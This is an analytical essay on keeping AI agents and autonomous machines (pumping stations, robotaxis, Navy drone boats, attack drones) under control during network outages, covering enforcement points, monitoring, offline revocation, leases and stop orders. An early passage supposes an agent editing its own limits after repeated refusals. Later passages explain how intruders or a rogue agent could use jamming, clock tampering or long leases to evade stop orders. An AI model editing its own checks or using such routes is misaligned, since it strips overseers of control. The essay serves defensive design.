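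Suppose, though, that AI agents had been running these sites, with an enforcement point between each agent and its machines. An intruder could cause damage by changing the enforcement point's list of limits, without taking over the agent, because the agent's ordinary mistakes would then reach the machines. In the cooling example, only one number, the minimum pump speed of 60%, protected the crew cleaning the heat exchanger. Anyone who could change that number to 40% could defeat the check while every component appeared to work normally.

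The agent itself might also change the limit. An agent that has permission to edit configuration files and keeps getting refusals could treat the limit as an obstacle to its task. The agent should therefore have no rights over the component that checks it, and the most important limits should be kept in a controller that a person has to unlock by hand.

Counting layers can overstate how well a plant is protected. The cooling plant had four: the AI in the cloud, the supervisory computer, the PLC and the safety system. If the supervisory computer can reprogram the PLC, an intruder who controls that computer has defeated both. If engineers also use it to program the safety system, that layer is lost too. The AI's own limits in the cloud don't help, because the intruder can ignore its requests. It helps to list everything an intruder could change from each computer and count only what remains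 as independent. A mechanical relief valve would count, but an AI checker on the same server as the agent, under the same administrator's account, would not.

The Polish case adds the problem of scale, because an attack can cut off many sites at once. If a company has 30 remote sites and each independently loses its link on one day in a hundred, three or more will be out of contact on about one day in 300. Two repair crews would usually be enough for those failures, but not for an attack that cuts off all 30 sites in a morning. Dragos, a security company that took part in the response, points out that operators often use the same configuration at many small sites, which lets attackers repeat what worked at the first one. Jamming can similarly cut off a group of drones all at once.

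This makes the choice of default harder. If every farm had needed a central computer's approval to keep running, the attackers could have stopped all the generation just by cutting the links. The farms could run without supervision, so the electricity kept flowing. But an AI controller that kept running on its own might also keep making a mistake that nobody could see. It would need local limits strict enough for a period without supervision, and the company would need to plan to lose supervision at every site at once.

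### Could AI monitoring have caught the attackers?

Supporters of AI monitoring can reply that these attacks left plenty of traces, and that AI is good at noticing faint patterns in large amounts of data. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 possible warning signs before the August shutdown at Petro Rabigh and judged that 14 were relatively likely to be noticed. It estimates that acting on these could have reduced the time needed to understand the attack to less than 10 days. Full understanding actually came about 90 days after the shutdown.

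More recently, attackers launched a program to destroy files at a large Polish heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but monitoring software on the plant's computers detected what it was doing and stopped it on over 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* argues for monitoring industrial networks too, because attackers with enough access can stop a process with commands that look normal. Netresec sells monitoring tools, but CERT Polska also recommends watching for unusual traffic.

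This is good evidence for monitoring, but not specifically for AI. The software at the large plant applied a fixed rule, raising an alarm when a program started to change its decoy files. The same software had detected a probable theft of passwords between March and July. Those may or may not have been the same intruders, but the plant evidently didn't close off its network in response to that warning.

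An AI monitor could find things that a decoy misses, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose it reads 20,000 messages a day at each of 30 sites and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have 60 false alarms to investigate every day. At both Petro Rabigh and the smaller Polish plant, people found an innocent explanation even when a machine had stopped. They would probably dismiss one alert in a long list even more easily.

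The other objection is that every monitor adds code and connections that attackers can use. At the Polish farms, the attackers got in through the devices that served as the sites' firewalls. An AI monitor that links to its vendor's cloud and can block commands would be a similarly attractive target. CISA and its partners made a related point in their December 2025 guidance, where they preferred that plants push data out to an AI rather than let the AI into their systems.

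That arrangement answers much of the objection. A monitor that receives a copy of the traffic over a one-way connection, and can only alert a person, may miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but an intruder can't use it to operate a valve. It would be slower than a monitor that can block commands, since a person has to act on the alert. There was time for that at the smaller Polish plant, where the attackers were searching the network for equipment on 21 December, eight days before they stopped the turbine. Even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alert would have been fast enough, provided somebody read its alerts over Christmas.

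## Permissions and stop orders without a network

The attackers in Poland cut the links that grid operators used to send commands. If an AI agent had been running one of the wind farms and started to misbehave, an order to stop it or withdraw its permissions would have needed the same links. A machine that may lose contact needs a way to check on its own whether a permission it received earlier is still valid.

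### What the network normally does

In most office systems, a central service stores the policy (the rules on who may do what), confirms the identity of whoever sends a request, and withdraws permissions when somebody leaves or a device is stolen. An agent proves its permission by presenting a token, and the receiving computer can check each token with the central service. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) offers this method for drones but notes that checking every token separately adds network traffic. As an alternative, it suggests downloading a list of withdrawn permissions once and reusing it.

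A stored list still works when the network fails, but it can go out of date. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a design for networks of small connected devices, an authority republishes the list whenever it changes, and a server fetches the current version on a timer. If the server lost contact and kept using its last copy, a device that the owner had since expelled could still log in.

*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) explains that a machine can reject an expired permission on its own, but that cancelling a permission early requires the owner to get fresh evidence to the machine. The alternative is to issue permissions so short-lived that the owner can accept waiting for them to expire, which is the only option when nobody can reach the machine. *Are We There Yet?* (2025), a survey of digital identity systems, found little research on how to verify or revoke credentials offline.

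### What the machine has to carry

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built a prototype that stores most of what a disconnected machine needs to check commands. The prototype is for military unmanned vehicles that people steer from ground stations, but the same checks could apply to commands from an AI agent.

Before a mission, staff bring all the equipment together and load each device with its own keys, the mission policy, the commander's public key and empty revocation lists. The commander signs every permission with a private key. A vehicle can verify the signature without a network by using the public key, but it can't use that key to sign permissions.

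Each permission names one ground station and one vehicle, lists the operations it covers, and has a start and an end time. When a vehicle receives a permission, it checks these details and makes sure the permission is not on its stored list of revoked permissions. The list also expires, and the vehicle accepts no new permission without a valid list. This limits what an enemy can gain by blocking updates, although a long outage will also shut out legitimate ground stations.

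The machine also needs a log that shows tampering. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. An intruder who controls the machine and its signing key could rewrite every later entry as well, so the machine should send out its latest fingerprint regularly while the link works. Entries made during an outage lack this protection until contact returns.

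Finally, somebody at the site has to be able to stop the machine. A switch wired to the local controller works without a network, but someone has to be there to use it. At the pumping station, forty kilometres from the control room, the nearest person with a key might be an hour away.

### Proposals and tests

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, published by Errico in February 2026, is a specification for products that check the actions of AI agents. Its examples are agents that query databases and send emails. The product must intercept each action before it runs and compare it with the policy, the user's original request and what the agent has already done. It can then allow the action, block it, alter it, ask a person, or defer it until more information arrives.

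Under the specification, a product must not have a mode that lets actions bypass the policy, and it must refuse any deferred action that times out. It must check that the identity behind each action is current and has not been revoked. For every action, it must also sign a receipt that an auditor can verify offline.

These defaults are sensible for email, but at a pumping station with no network link they could keep the bypass valve shut while the main bursts. Errico doesn't set out how a product should work while disconnected, or how old a revocation check may be. The specification also leaves physical attacks and attacks that overwhelm the checking system to other safeguards, and it includes no measurements.

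In April, the software company Vanta donated the AARM specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body (Errico, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The Alliance now runs the working group that develops it. In August, Airia (2026) announced that its gateway conformed to AARM. Even if an independent body confirmed this, it wouldn't show how the gateway behaves when it loses its network connection.

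Google Cloud's proposal has the opposite priority, which is to keep the agent working. Besides the local model and fixed interlocks, Meyer and Larmanjat recommend a security chip that validates the operating system and the agent's software before the device starts. This can detect replaced software, but genuine software may still behave badly. They also want operators to be able to halt a rogue agent while it is disconnected, as a remote site requires. The article doesn't explain how to do this and reports no tests.

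The third proposal is government advice, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written by CISA and four US government partners and published on 29 April 2026. Zero trust means that being inside the network isn't enough to get access, and that the system keeps validating each user and device. Taken literally, this could require constant contact with an identity service. The guide warns that applying office methods wholesale to operational technology is "neither reasonable nor feasible", and advises operators to build each zone of a plant so that its critical functions rely as little as possible on outside networks.

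CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable. Plants should write down the procedure in advance and may need "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only in an emergency. These accounts should be short-lived and strictly audited. The response plan should also specify who may disconnect equipment and when they should do it.

The guide prefers digital signatures to full encryption, partly because signed, unencrypted messages stay readable when a certificate expires, so the plant can keep running. This helps only if the receiving equipment still acts on messages whose signatures it can no longer validate. That may be acceptable for a temperature reading but would be dangerous for a command to start a pump. The guide doesn't discuss AI, and it offers advice rather than a tested design.

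| Proposal | What it offers a machine with no link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AARM (Errico) | refusal on timeout; receipts that auditors can verify offline | specification only; a vendor claims conformance |
| Google Cloud (Meyer and Larmanjat) | local model, security chip, interlocks | vendor's proposal, no reported tests |
| Zero-trust guide (CISA) | self-sufficient zones, emergency accounts, local authority to disconnect | advice, no reported tests |
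| Military prototype (Rebolo and colleagues) | signed permissions that expire; stored revocation lists | timed on four computers over working links |

One of the four computers in the prototype stood in for the vehicle. The team timed how long it took to revoke one ground station's control and connect another, running each set-up seven times. This took 0.27 to 0.30 seconds over Wi-Fi and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when the commander's link used tactical radios. Revocation alone took about 0.03 seconds over Wi-Fi and 0.6 seconds with the radios. So a stop order can be fast when it gets through, but these timings don't cover orders that an enemy blocks.

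### How long should a lease last?

When a stop order can't get through, a machine can still be made to stop when its lease expires. Leases are an old idea. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a 1989 paper by Cary Gray and David Cheriton that used them to keep copies of computer files consistent.

In the worst case, the machine renews its lease just before the link drops, and the owner decides to stop it a moment later. The stop then takes effect when the lease runs out, so a lease of length *T* delays it by at most *T*. This is a reason to keep leases short, but a short lease will also run out during many harmless outages, and stopping causes problems of its own. A satellite outage, for example, has stranded Navy drone boats.

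Suppose outages last an hour on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. This means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The chance that it outlasts a fresh lease is

e^(−*T*/60 min)

The last column of the table assumes one outage a week.

| Lease, and longest delay to a blocked stop order | Chance that an outage outlasts it | Needless lapses a year |
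|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | about 40 |
| 1 hour | 37% | about 19 |
| 2 hours | 14% | about 7 |
| 4 hours | 2% | about 1 |

Each lapse would last an hour on average, so with 15-minute leases the machine would spend about 40 hours a year without permission to work. With 4-hour leases it would lose about one hour a year, but an agent that had gone wrong could continue for up to four hours.

These figures are for a lease that is fresh when the link drops. If the machine renews its lease only when the old one expires, an outage may begin with anything from zero to *T* remaining. The average chance of a lapse is then

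(60/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/60))

with *T* in minutes. For a 4-hour lease, this is 25% instead of 2%. Renewing every minute brings it back to about 2% without lengthening the worst delay to a stop order.

Nobody would approve a renewal every minute by hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people too often leads to broad "remember my approval" grants. Automatic renewal avoids this, but then a valid lease shows only that the central computer was working, not that anyone was watching the agent.

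### Different leases for different actions

Not every permission needs the same lease. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the maximum length for software agents by dividing a constant by a weight for risk:

longest lease = *L* / *w*

If *L* is 60 minutes, the agent may hold permission to read data (*w* = 1) for 60 minutes, but permission to change it (*w* = 3) for only 20 minutes.

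For a machine, the weight should also depend on what happens when the permission lapses. At the pumping station, permission to start a large pump could lapse after 15 minutes, while permission to sound an alarm or drain a flooded pump room never lapses. The agent would then lose its more dangerous options soon after losing contact but keep the ones that protect the station.

This is harder when one actuator does both jobs. Suppose an AI-driven crane at a remote quarry is holding a two-tonne block when its lease runs out. If the lapse cuts all power to the hoist, a brake holds the block in the air. That is safe for a while, but not in a rising wind or if somebody has to walk underneath. The crane has to lower the block with the same motor that lifted it.

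Here the designer can attach the permissions to movements instead of the motor. The local controller can tell lifting from lowering by the motor's direction. It could refuse to lift after 15 minutes, but always allow slow lowering inside a fenced area while its sensors show nobody below. However, the owner can't withdraw this permanent permission to lower during an outage. An intruder who controlled the agent could still lower the block onto a parked truck, so the permanent permission should cover as little as possible.

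An agent can also combine several narrow leases to do something dangerous. Suppose one lease lets the crane swing over a footpath with an empty hook, and another lets it lift blocks in the yard. An agent that combined the two could swing a block over the footpath. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) rules this out by requiring that each action, with all its effects, fall under a single valid lease.

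The method fails for the pumping station's bypass valve, because the same movement that saves the main could drown a repair crew. The crew still needs its padlock, whichever lease is chosen.

### When the outage is deliberate

The table doesn't apply to outages caused by an adversary, who can choose when they start and how long they last. Short leases help an attacker who wants to stop the machine, since 15 minutes of jamming is enough. If the attacker has already taken control of the agent, long leases are more useful, because jamming can block the owner's stop order until the lease expires.

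No lease length protects against both, but the designer can make a lapse less useful to an attacker. If the pumping station returns to ordinary automatic control when the agent's lease expires, jamming stops the agent without cutting off the water supply.

A stop order may also be able to reach a vehicle through other devices. In the prototype by Rebolo and colleagues, every device that receives a newer revocation list passes it on, so a vehicle that can't receive the commander's signal may get the list from a neighbour. That would help if the jamming affected only part of the network.

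An enemy who captures a ground station gets its keys and any unexpired permissions. The radio's encryption doesn't help, because the commands come from a genuine station. The commander can revoke the station, but the vehicle will keep accepting its commands until the revocation list arrives. If the enemy blocks the list, the vehicle will accept them until the permissions expire.

A captured device shouldn't be able to cancel other machines' permissions. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), all active drones share a key for group messages, so a captured drone could encrypt a false revocation order, but the others would reject it because it lacked the ground station's signature. At the next key change, the ground station sends the new key only to drones it hasn't revoked.

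None of this makes the captured machine safe. An enemy with enough time and skill might remove the component that checks the lease, and the lease's expiry would then have no effect.

Leases also depend on a clock. An attacker can set it back to keep an old lease valid, or forward to make every lease expire at once. Rebolo and colleagues list attempts to desynchronise clocks as a threat, but they assume that clocks stay synchronised closely enough for devices to detect replayed messages. Devices discard messages with timestamps outside a 400-millisecond window, so a vehicle whose clock is off by a second could reject a genuine revocation list.

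It is safer to count elapsed time on a timer that outsiders can't set. The machine includes a random number in each renewal request, the owner signs that number in the reply, and the machine counts the lease from when it sent the request. A delayed reply gives it no extra time, and it rejects a recording of an old reply because the number is wrong. A timer that drifts by 100 parts per million (an illustrative figure) will be off by only 1.4 seconds after four hours. After a restart, the machine should treat its leases as expired because it can't measure how long it was off.

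### When contact returns

Restoring the link can also be dangerous. Orders may have piled up at both ends, and they may arrive out of sequence. Suppose that, while the link is down, the control room sends the pumping station an order at 1:10 a.m. to start a pump, then cancels it at 1:30. If the link returns at 2 a.m. and the start order arrives before the cancellation, the pump starts even though the order has been cancelled.

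The station should therefore get the latest revocation list and policy before it acts on anything else. Both need a signature and a version number that only goes up, so nobody can pass off an old version as new. The station can then discard old orders to start or open something and ask for fresh ones. It should normally obey an old stop order unless a newer order replaces it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless start. For equipment such as a cooling pump, "stop" has to mean going to a safe state rather than switching off.

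Jobs that the agent scheduled before the outage need more care. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation withdraws its manager's permission. The export must not run if the agent's right to export depended entirely on the manager, but it may run if somebody else had independently granted the same right. A list of what the agent could do before the withdrawal doesn't distinguish these cases, so the station also needs a record of who granted each permission.

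The station then has to send its logs back. Each entry should include the version of the policy in force on site, or reviewers may blame the station for breaking a rule it had never received. Some outcomes will also be unknown. If the link failed just as the control room sent "open the valve by 10%", sending the command again might open the valve by 20% in total, so the operator should read the valve's position first.

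If the outage may have been an attack, the owner also has to check whether the site still runs the right software. CISA recommends engineering software that can compare a controller's running code with its backup, and advises plants to keep licensed copies of that software on site. Until the comparison is complete, the central system should treat the site's reports, including its log, as suspect.

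A lock set on site to protect a repair crew should stay in force, even if a newer instruction arrives, until the engineer who set it, or somebody who has checked that the crew is out, removes it. Suppose that at 1:30 a.m. a repair crew arrives at the station, and an engineer uses the emergency account to lock the bypass valve in the controller. At 1:40 the control room, which can't see this, issues a new policy that lets the agent open the valve. If the station applied the latest policy at 2 a.m., it would remove the lock while people were in the pipe.

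## Robotaxis and Navy drone boats that stopped

Stopping may be harmless for a pump, but a vehicle that stops in traffic gets in everyone else's way. In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco and Wuhan, and US Navy drone boats stopped off California, often many at a time. At least some of these vehicles stopped as their designers intended.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

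On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis there, told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first ask a remote human agent to confirm that it can go. It then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

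The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above the usual volume, the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions with failed signals, waiting for an answer. The sun set at about that time, though Waymo doesn't mention this as a cause. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

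Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They could therefore usually handle the junctions, and the bottleneck was human approval. The check failed closed, so a car without approval stayed stopped in the road.

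### How the queue builds up

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time to help a fleet of 3,000 cars. That can be plenty when cars need help at different times, but in a power failure hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

Suppose that 800 cars share a group of agents who can answer 40 requests a minute, and that a car doesn't move until it gets its answer (invented figures). Once the agents are fully occupied, the average wait is

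wait = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests

The first term is 20 minutes. If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, the agents keep up and nobody waits long. If driving time falls to 10 minutes, the wait is also 10 minutes, so half the cars are stopped at any moment. With 5 minutes of driving, the wait is 15 minutes and three-quarters are stopped. The delay is negligible until demand reaches the agents' capacity and then grows quickly, which fits a trouble-free afternoon followed by a bad evening.

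Doubling the number of agents or halving the number of questions would remove the 10-minute wait. Hurrying the agents is riskier. The robotaxi companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance, says a federal inquiry into a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Approving a blocked car's request first doesn't help, because the car still can't move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would.

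Poor connectivity may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* said that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its account to the regulator, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and didn't mention connectivity, so it is unclear how much connectivity contributed.

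### An answer that is late but not missing

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Waymo replied that a car that loses communication with the agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Most of the cars at the dark junctions had probably not lost communication. They were in a queue for an answer, and they seem to have had no time limit after which they would treat a very late answer as a missing one.

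*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a better rule for Aurora's driverless trucks. If a remote specialist doesn't respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, so it doesn't have to work out whether the link is down or the specialist is busy. But Aurora doesn't say how long the truck waits, and a truck that waited ten minutes in a lane would have the same problem as the robotaxis.

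Zoox, another robotaxi company, tries to prevent the queue. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Making fewer cars available helps most if it starts early, because cars already on the road still have to leave it.

### What the stopped cars cost the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building and got in the way at the substation where the outage had started. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

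Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new rides but doesn't clear the junctions. Emergency dispatchers who needed to get the road cleared had to wait in a second queue for human help. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city was also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

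SFMTA admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Its individual cases are still good evidence that stopping can endanger people outside the vehicle, whom the car's own risk assessment may leave out.

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in questions about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. This is sensible because one person's decision about a district can replace hundreds about single junctions. But the marker has to reach the cars, and an earthquake might take down the mobile network along with the power. A car could instead detect a blackout by itself after passing several dark signals in a row. It would still have to recognise a police officer directing traffic by hand, as officers did that evening.

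At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved hotline training and created a system for prioritising problems. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue for the current rulemaking. The city wants compulsory emergency plans whose requirements grow with a company's fleet size. The city has the stronger case, because the same shared weakness would cause a larger obstruction in a larger fleet.

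### Is a stop in the road a safe state?

Engineers call a self-driving car's safe state a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for how safe that condition must be. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's scale, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

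Making a stopped car pull over can also do harm, as an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a side impact is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but this car should have stayed still. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars also pull over after a collision, whether or not an agent confirms the collision. The manoeuvre is safe only if the car can confirm that nobody is underneath or in the way. A remote agent would need to check the same thing, which takes more than a view of the road ahead.

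So neither stopping nor moving is always safe. The cars in December 2025 needed to clear the junctions, while the car in October 2023 needed to stay still. A designer can write a rule for each situation, but the car has to recognise which one it is in.

### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. AP reports that police blamed an unspecified "system malfunction" and that nobody was injured. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. and mentions minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway.

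One passenger told Chinese media that a screen in the car showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. GDN Online reports that other passengers hesitated to open the doors because of heavy traffic.

A stop on an expressway is more dangerous than one at a junction because the drivers behind need more room to brake. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² (illustrative figures), a driver needs about 23 metres to stop from 36 km/h and about 75 metres from 80 km/h. Drivers are also less likely to expect a car to stop on an expressway.

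The cause in Wuhan is less certain than in San Francisco. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in the cloud connection or the software had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. That would explain why so many stopped at once, but the analysts were guessing. Alvarez (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, reported on 29 April that the cause was still unconfirmed, that Apollo Go's Wuhan service was suspended, and that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits.

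Some companies let remote staff move a stopped car. In their letters to Markey, Tesla says its operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and Waymo says it has a tool for edging a car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which it has used only in training. Both methods need a working link, a free operator and a car that can still respond. If the fault in Wuhan was in the cloud connection, such a tool might have failed along with the cars.

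### The Navy's boats, April to August 2025

The Navy's drone boats look like speedboats without seats. The Navy and the companies have said little about the boats' tests, so much of what is public comes from documents and sources that reporters cited.

The first problem was an overloaded link. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Navy safety report on tests of boats and flying drones in California in April 2025. The connection through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, was unreliable because controlling several vehicles used so much data. The safety report also identified problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

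In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post by Law in Action, says that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and that crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Loizos (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, says that more than a dozen boats failed and that sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

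Anduril's account is harder to find. In response to reports that its Altius flying drones had crashed, Anduril said that failures are part of development, according to OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, a machine-written digest of press coverage. That is a fair point about tests in general, but it doesn't explain why the boats rejected their inputs.

In July, a boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, but its account of the cause comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment, as did the boats' makers, Saronic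 and BlackSea.

The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product.

In August, a global Starlink outage cut off about two dozen Navy drone boats off California and halted their test for almost an hour. Reuters, in a story published by MarineLink, attributes this to Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Connections had also dropped intermittently during other tests in the preceding weeks, for reasons that weren't immediately clear. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network.

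### Different causes need different remedies

From the shore or the pavement, all these vehicles looked much the same, but their troubles had at least four causes.

| Cause | Where it happened | What could help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many questions for the human helpers | San Francisco | fewer questions; a time limit on waiting | a second link |
| Overloaded link | Navy tests, April | less data from each boat; priority for short commands | more operators |
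| Software fault | Navy tests, May and July; possibly Wuhan | a separate, simple controller; tow boats | a better link |
| Lost link | Navy tests, August | a link on another network; a fallback on board | more operators |

The April problem resembles the queue in San Francisco, except that data piled up instead of questions. Suppose a link carries 40 megabits a second and each boat sends 4 megabits a second of video. Ten boats would fill the link, and 24 would need 96 megabits a second. If each boat normally sent only its position and condition, at 0.02 megabits a second, all 24 would need less than half a megabit a second. Operators could then request video from one or two boats at a time, which would leave room on the link for a stop order.

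The vehicles in each fleet also shared something that could fail for all of them at once. The boats in August shared a satellite network. Waymo's cars shared a pool of agents and tended to send them the same question. Waymo has four remote assistance centres and moves work to another if one fails. This protects the fleet against a fire at one centre but not against a surge of questions, because all four centres have to answer them.

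Backup links, like a plant's layers of protection, have to be independent. Suppose a satellite link is down 0.1% of the time and a backup radio 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 5 minutes a year. But if both links pass through one server on shore that is also down 0.1% of the time, the boats are out of contact for almost nine hours a year, about as long as with the satellite link alone.

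The vehicles also share software, and a second radio doesn't protect them from a fault in it. An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing each update on a few vehicles first. This wouldn't have helped in San Francisco, where the rule about asking for confirmation had worked during smaller outages and caused trouble only when hundreds of cars used it at once.

### Safeguard or obstacle?

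The case for stopping is strongest when the alternative is uncontrolled movement. A few weeks before the July collision, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. According to Reuters, the support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. An idling boat is much less dangerous to the people beside it. In Wuhan, a car that had lost part of its driving system might have done more harm by continuing than by stopping.

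But the other boat hit the one that stalled in July, and in May crews had to clear idle boats out of the way overnight. An idling engine also doesn't hold a boat in place. A one-knot current would carry the boat a nautical mile in an hour, possibly into a shipping lane.

The hour without contact in August would have been far worse in war. The Navy wants such boats partly to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, where two dozen boats adrift would be easy targets. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap and widely available network outweigh this risk. He may be right, but the network would be a better value if the boats could do something useful when it fails.

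Stopping was a reasonable default for a drone boat on a test range with support boats nearby, and for a car that gets an answer in a few seconds. It isn't reasonable when nobody can come or when the wait lasts much longer than the designer expected. Designers therefore need to set a time limit on the stop and specify what the machine does when that limit expires.

### Return, hold position or continue

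A boat that loses contact has three main alternatives to idling, and each requires more equipment and software on board.

| Option | What the boat needs on board | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | a way to find its position, engine control, fuel, collision avoidance | it remains an easy target |
| Return | the same, plus a stored route and enough fuel for the trip | the boats may crowd together or lead an enemy to their base |
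| Continue within limits | the same, plus a stored task, a permitted area and a time limit | nobody can correct a mistake |

All three depend on knowing where the boat is. Satellite navigation may keep working when Starlink fails, but an enemy who jams one may well jam the other. The boat would then have to estimate its position from compass and speed readings, radar or a view of the coast, and the estimate would become less certain the longer it travelled without a fix.

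A boat also has to start its return while it has enough fuel to get back. From 60 nautical miles offshore, the trip takes three hours at 20 knots. If the boat first waits an hour for the link, it also needs enough fuel to hold position for that hour. If two dozen boats turn for the same pier at once, they face gridlock like San Francisco's. Different waiting times or separate meeting points offshore would spread them out.

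Letting a boat keep moving is the most useful option in war and the hardest to justify. A lease can limit how long it continues, and the boat can be programmed to stay inside a stored area. Permission to keep moving along a route should not include permission to attack, because attacking is a separate decision with much higher stakes.

A designer can combine these options. A survey boat might hold position for ten minutes in case the link returns, finish the line it is surveying if the water is clear, and then return home. A robotaxi might wait 30 seconds for an agent, then cross the junction if it can safely, and park in the next free space.

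This might not have helped in May, when the boats' software was rejecting commands. If the same software plans the route home, the boat may not go anywhere. A separate controller with its own battery could at least switch on warning lights, broadcast the boat's position and drop a sea anchor to slow its drift. That would make a stopped boat much easier to avoid in peacetime, but in war the lights and radio signal would also make it easier to hit.

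## Attack drones in Ukraine after the link is lost

An attack drone that loses contact a few hundred metres from its target will hit something within seconds, whereas a drone boat can idle until somebody tows it away. Attack drones in Ukraine constantly lose contact because both armies jam radio links all along the front. Both armies have therefore fitted drones with software that can finish an attack without the pilot, and in a few reported cases the software has also chosen the target.

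### Why the link fails near the target

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so at the drone's receiver

jamming ÷ commands = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

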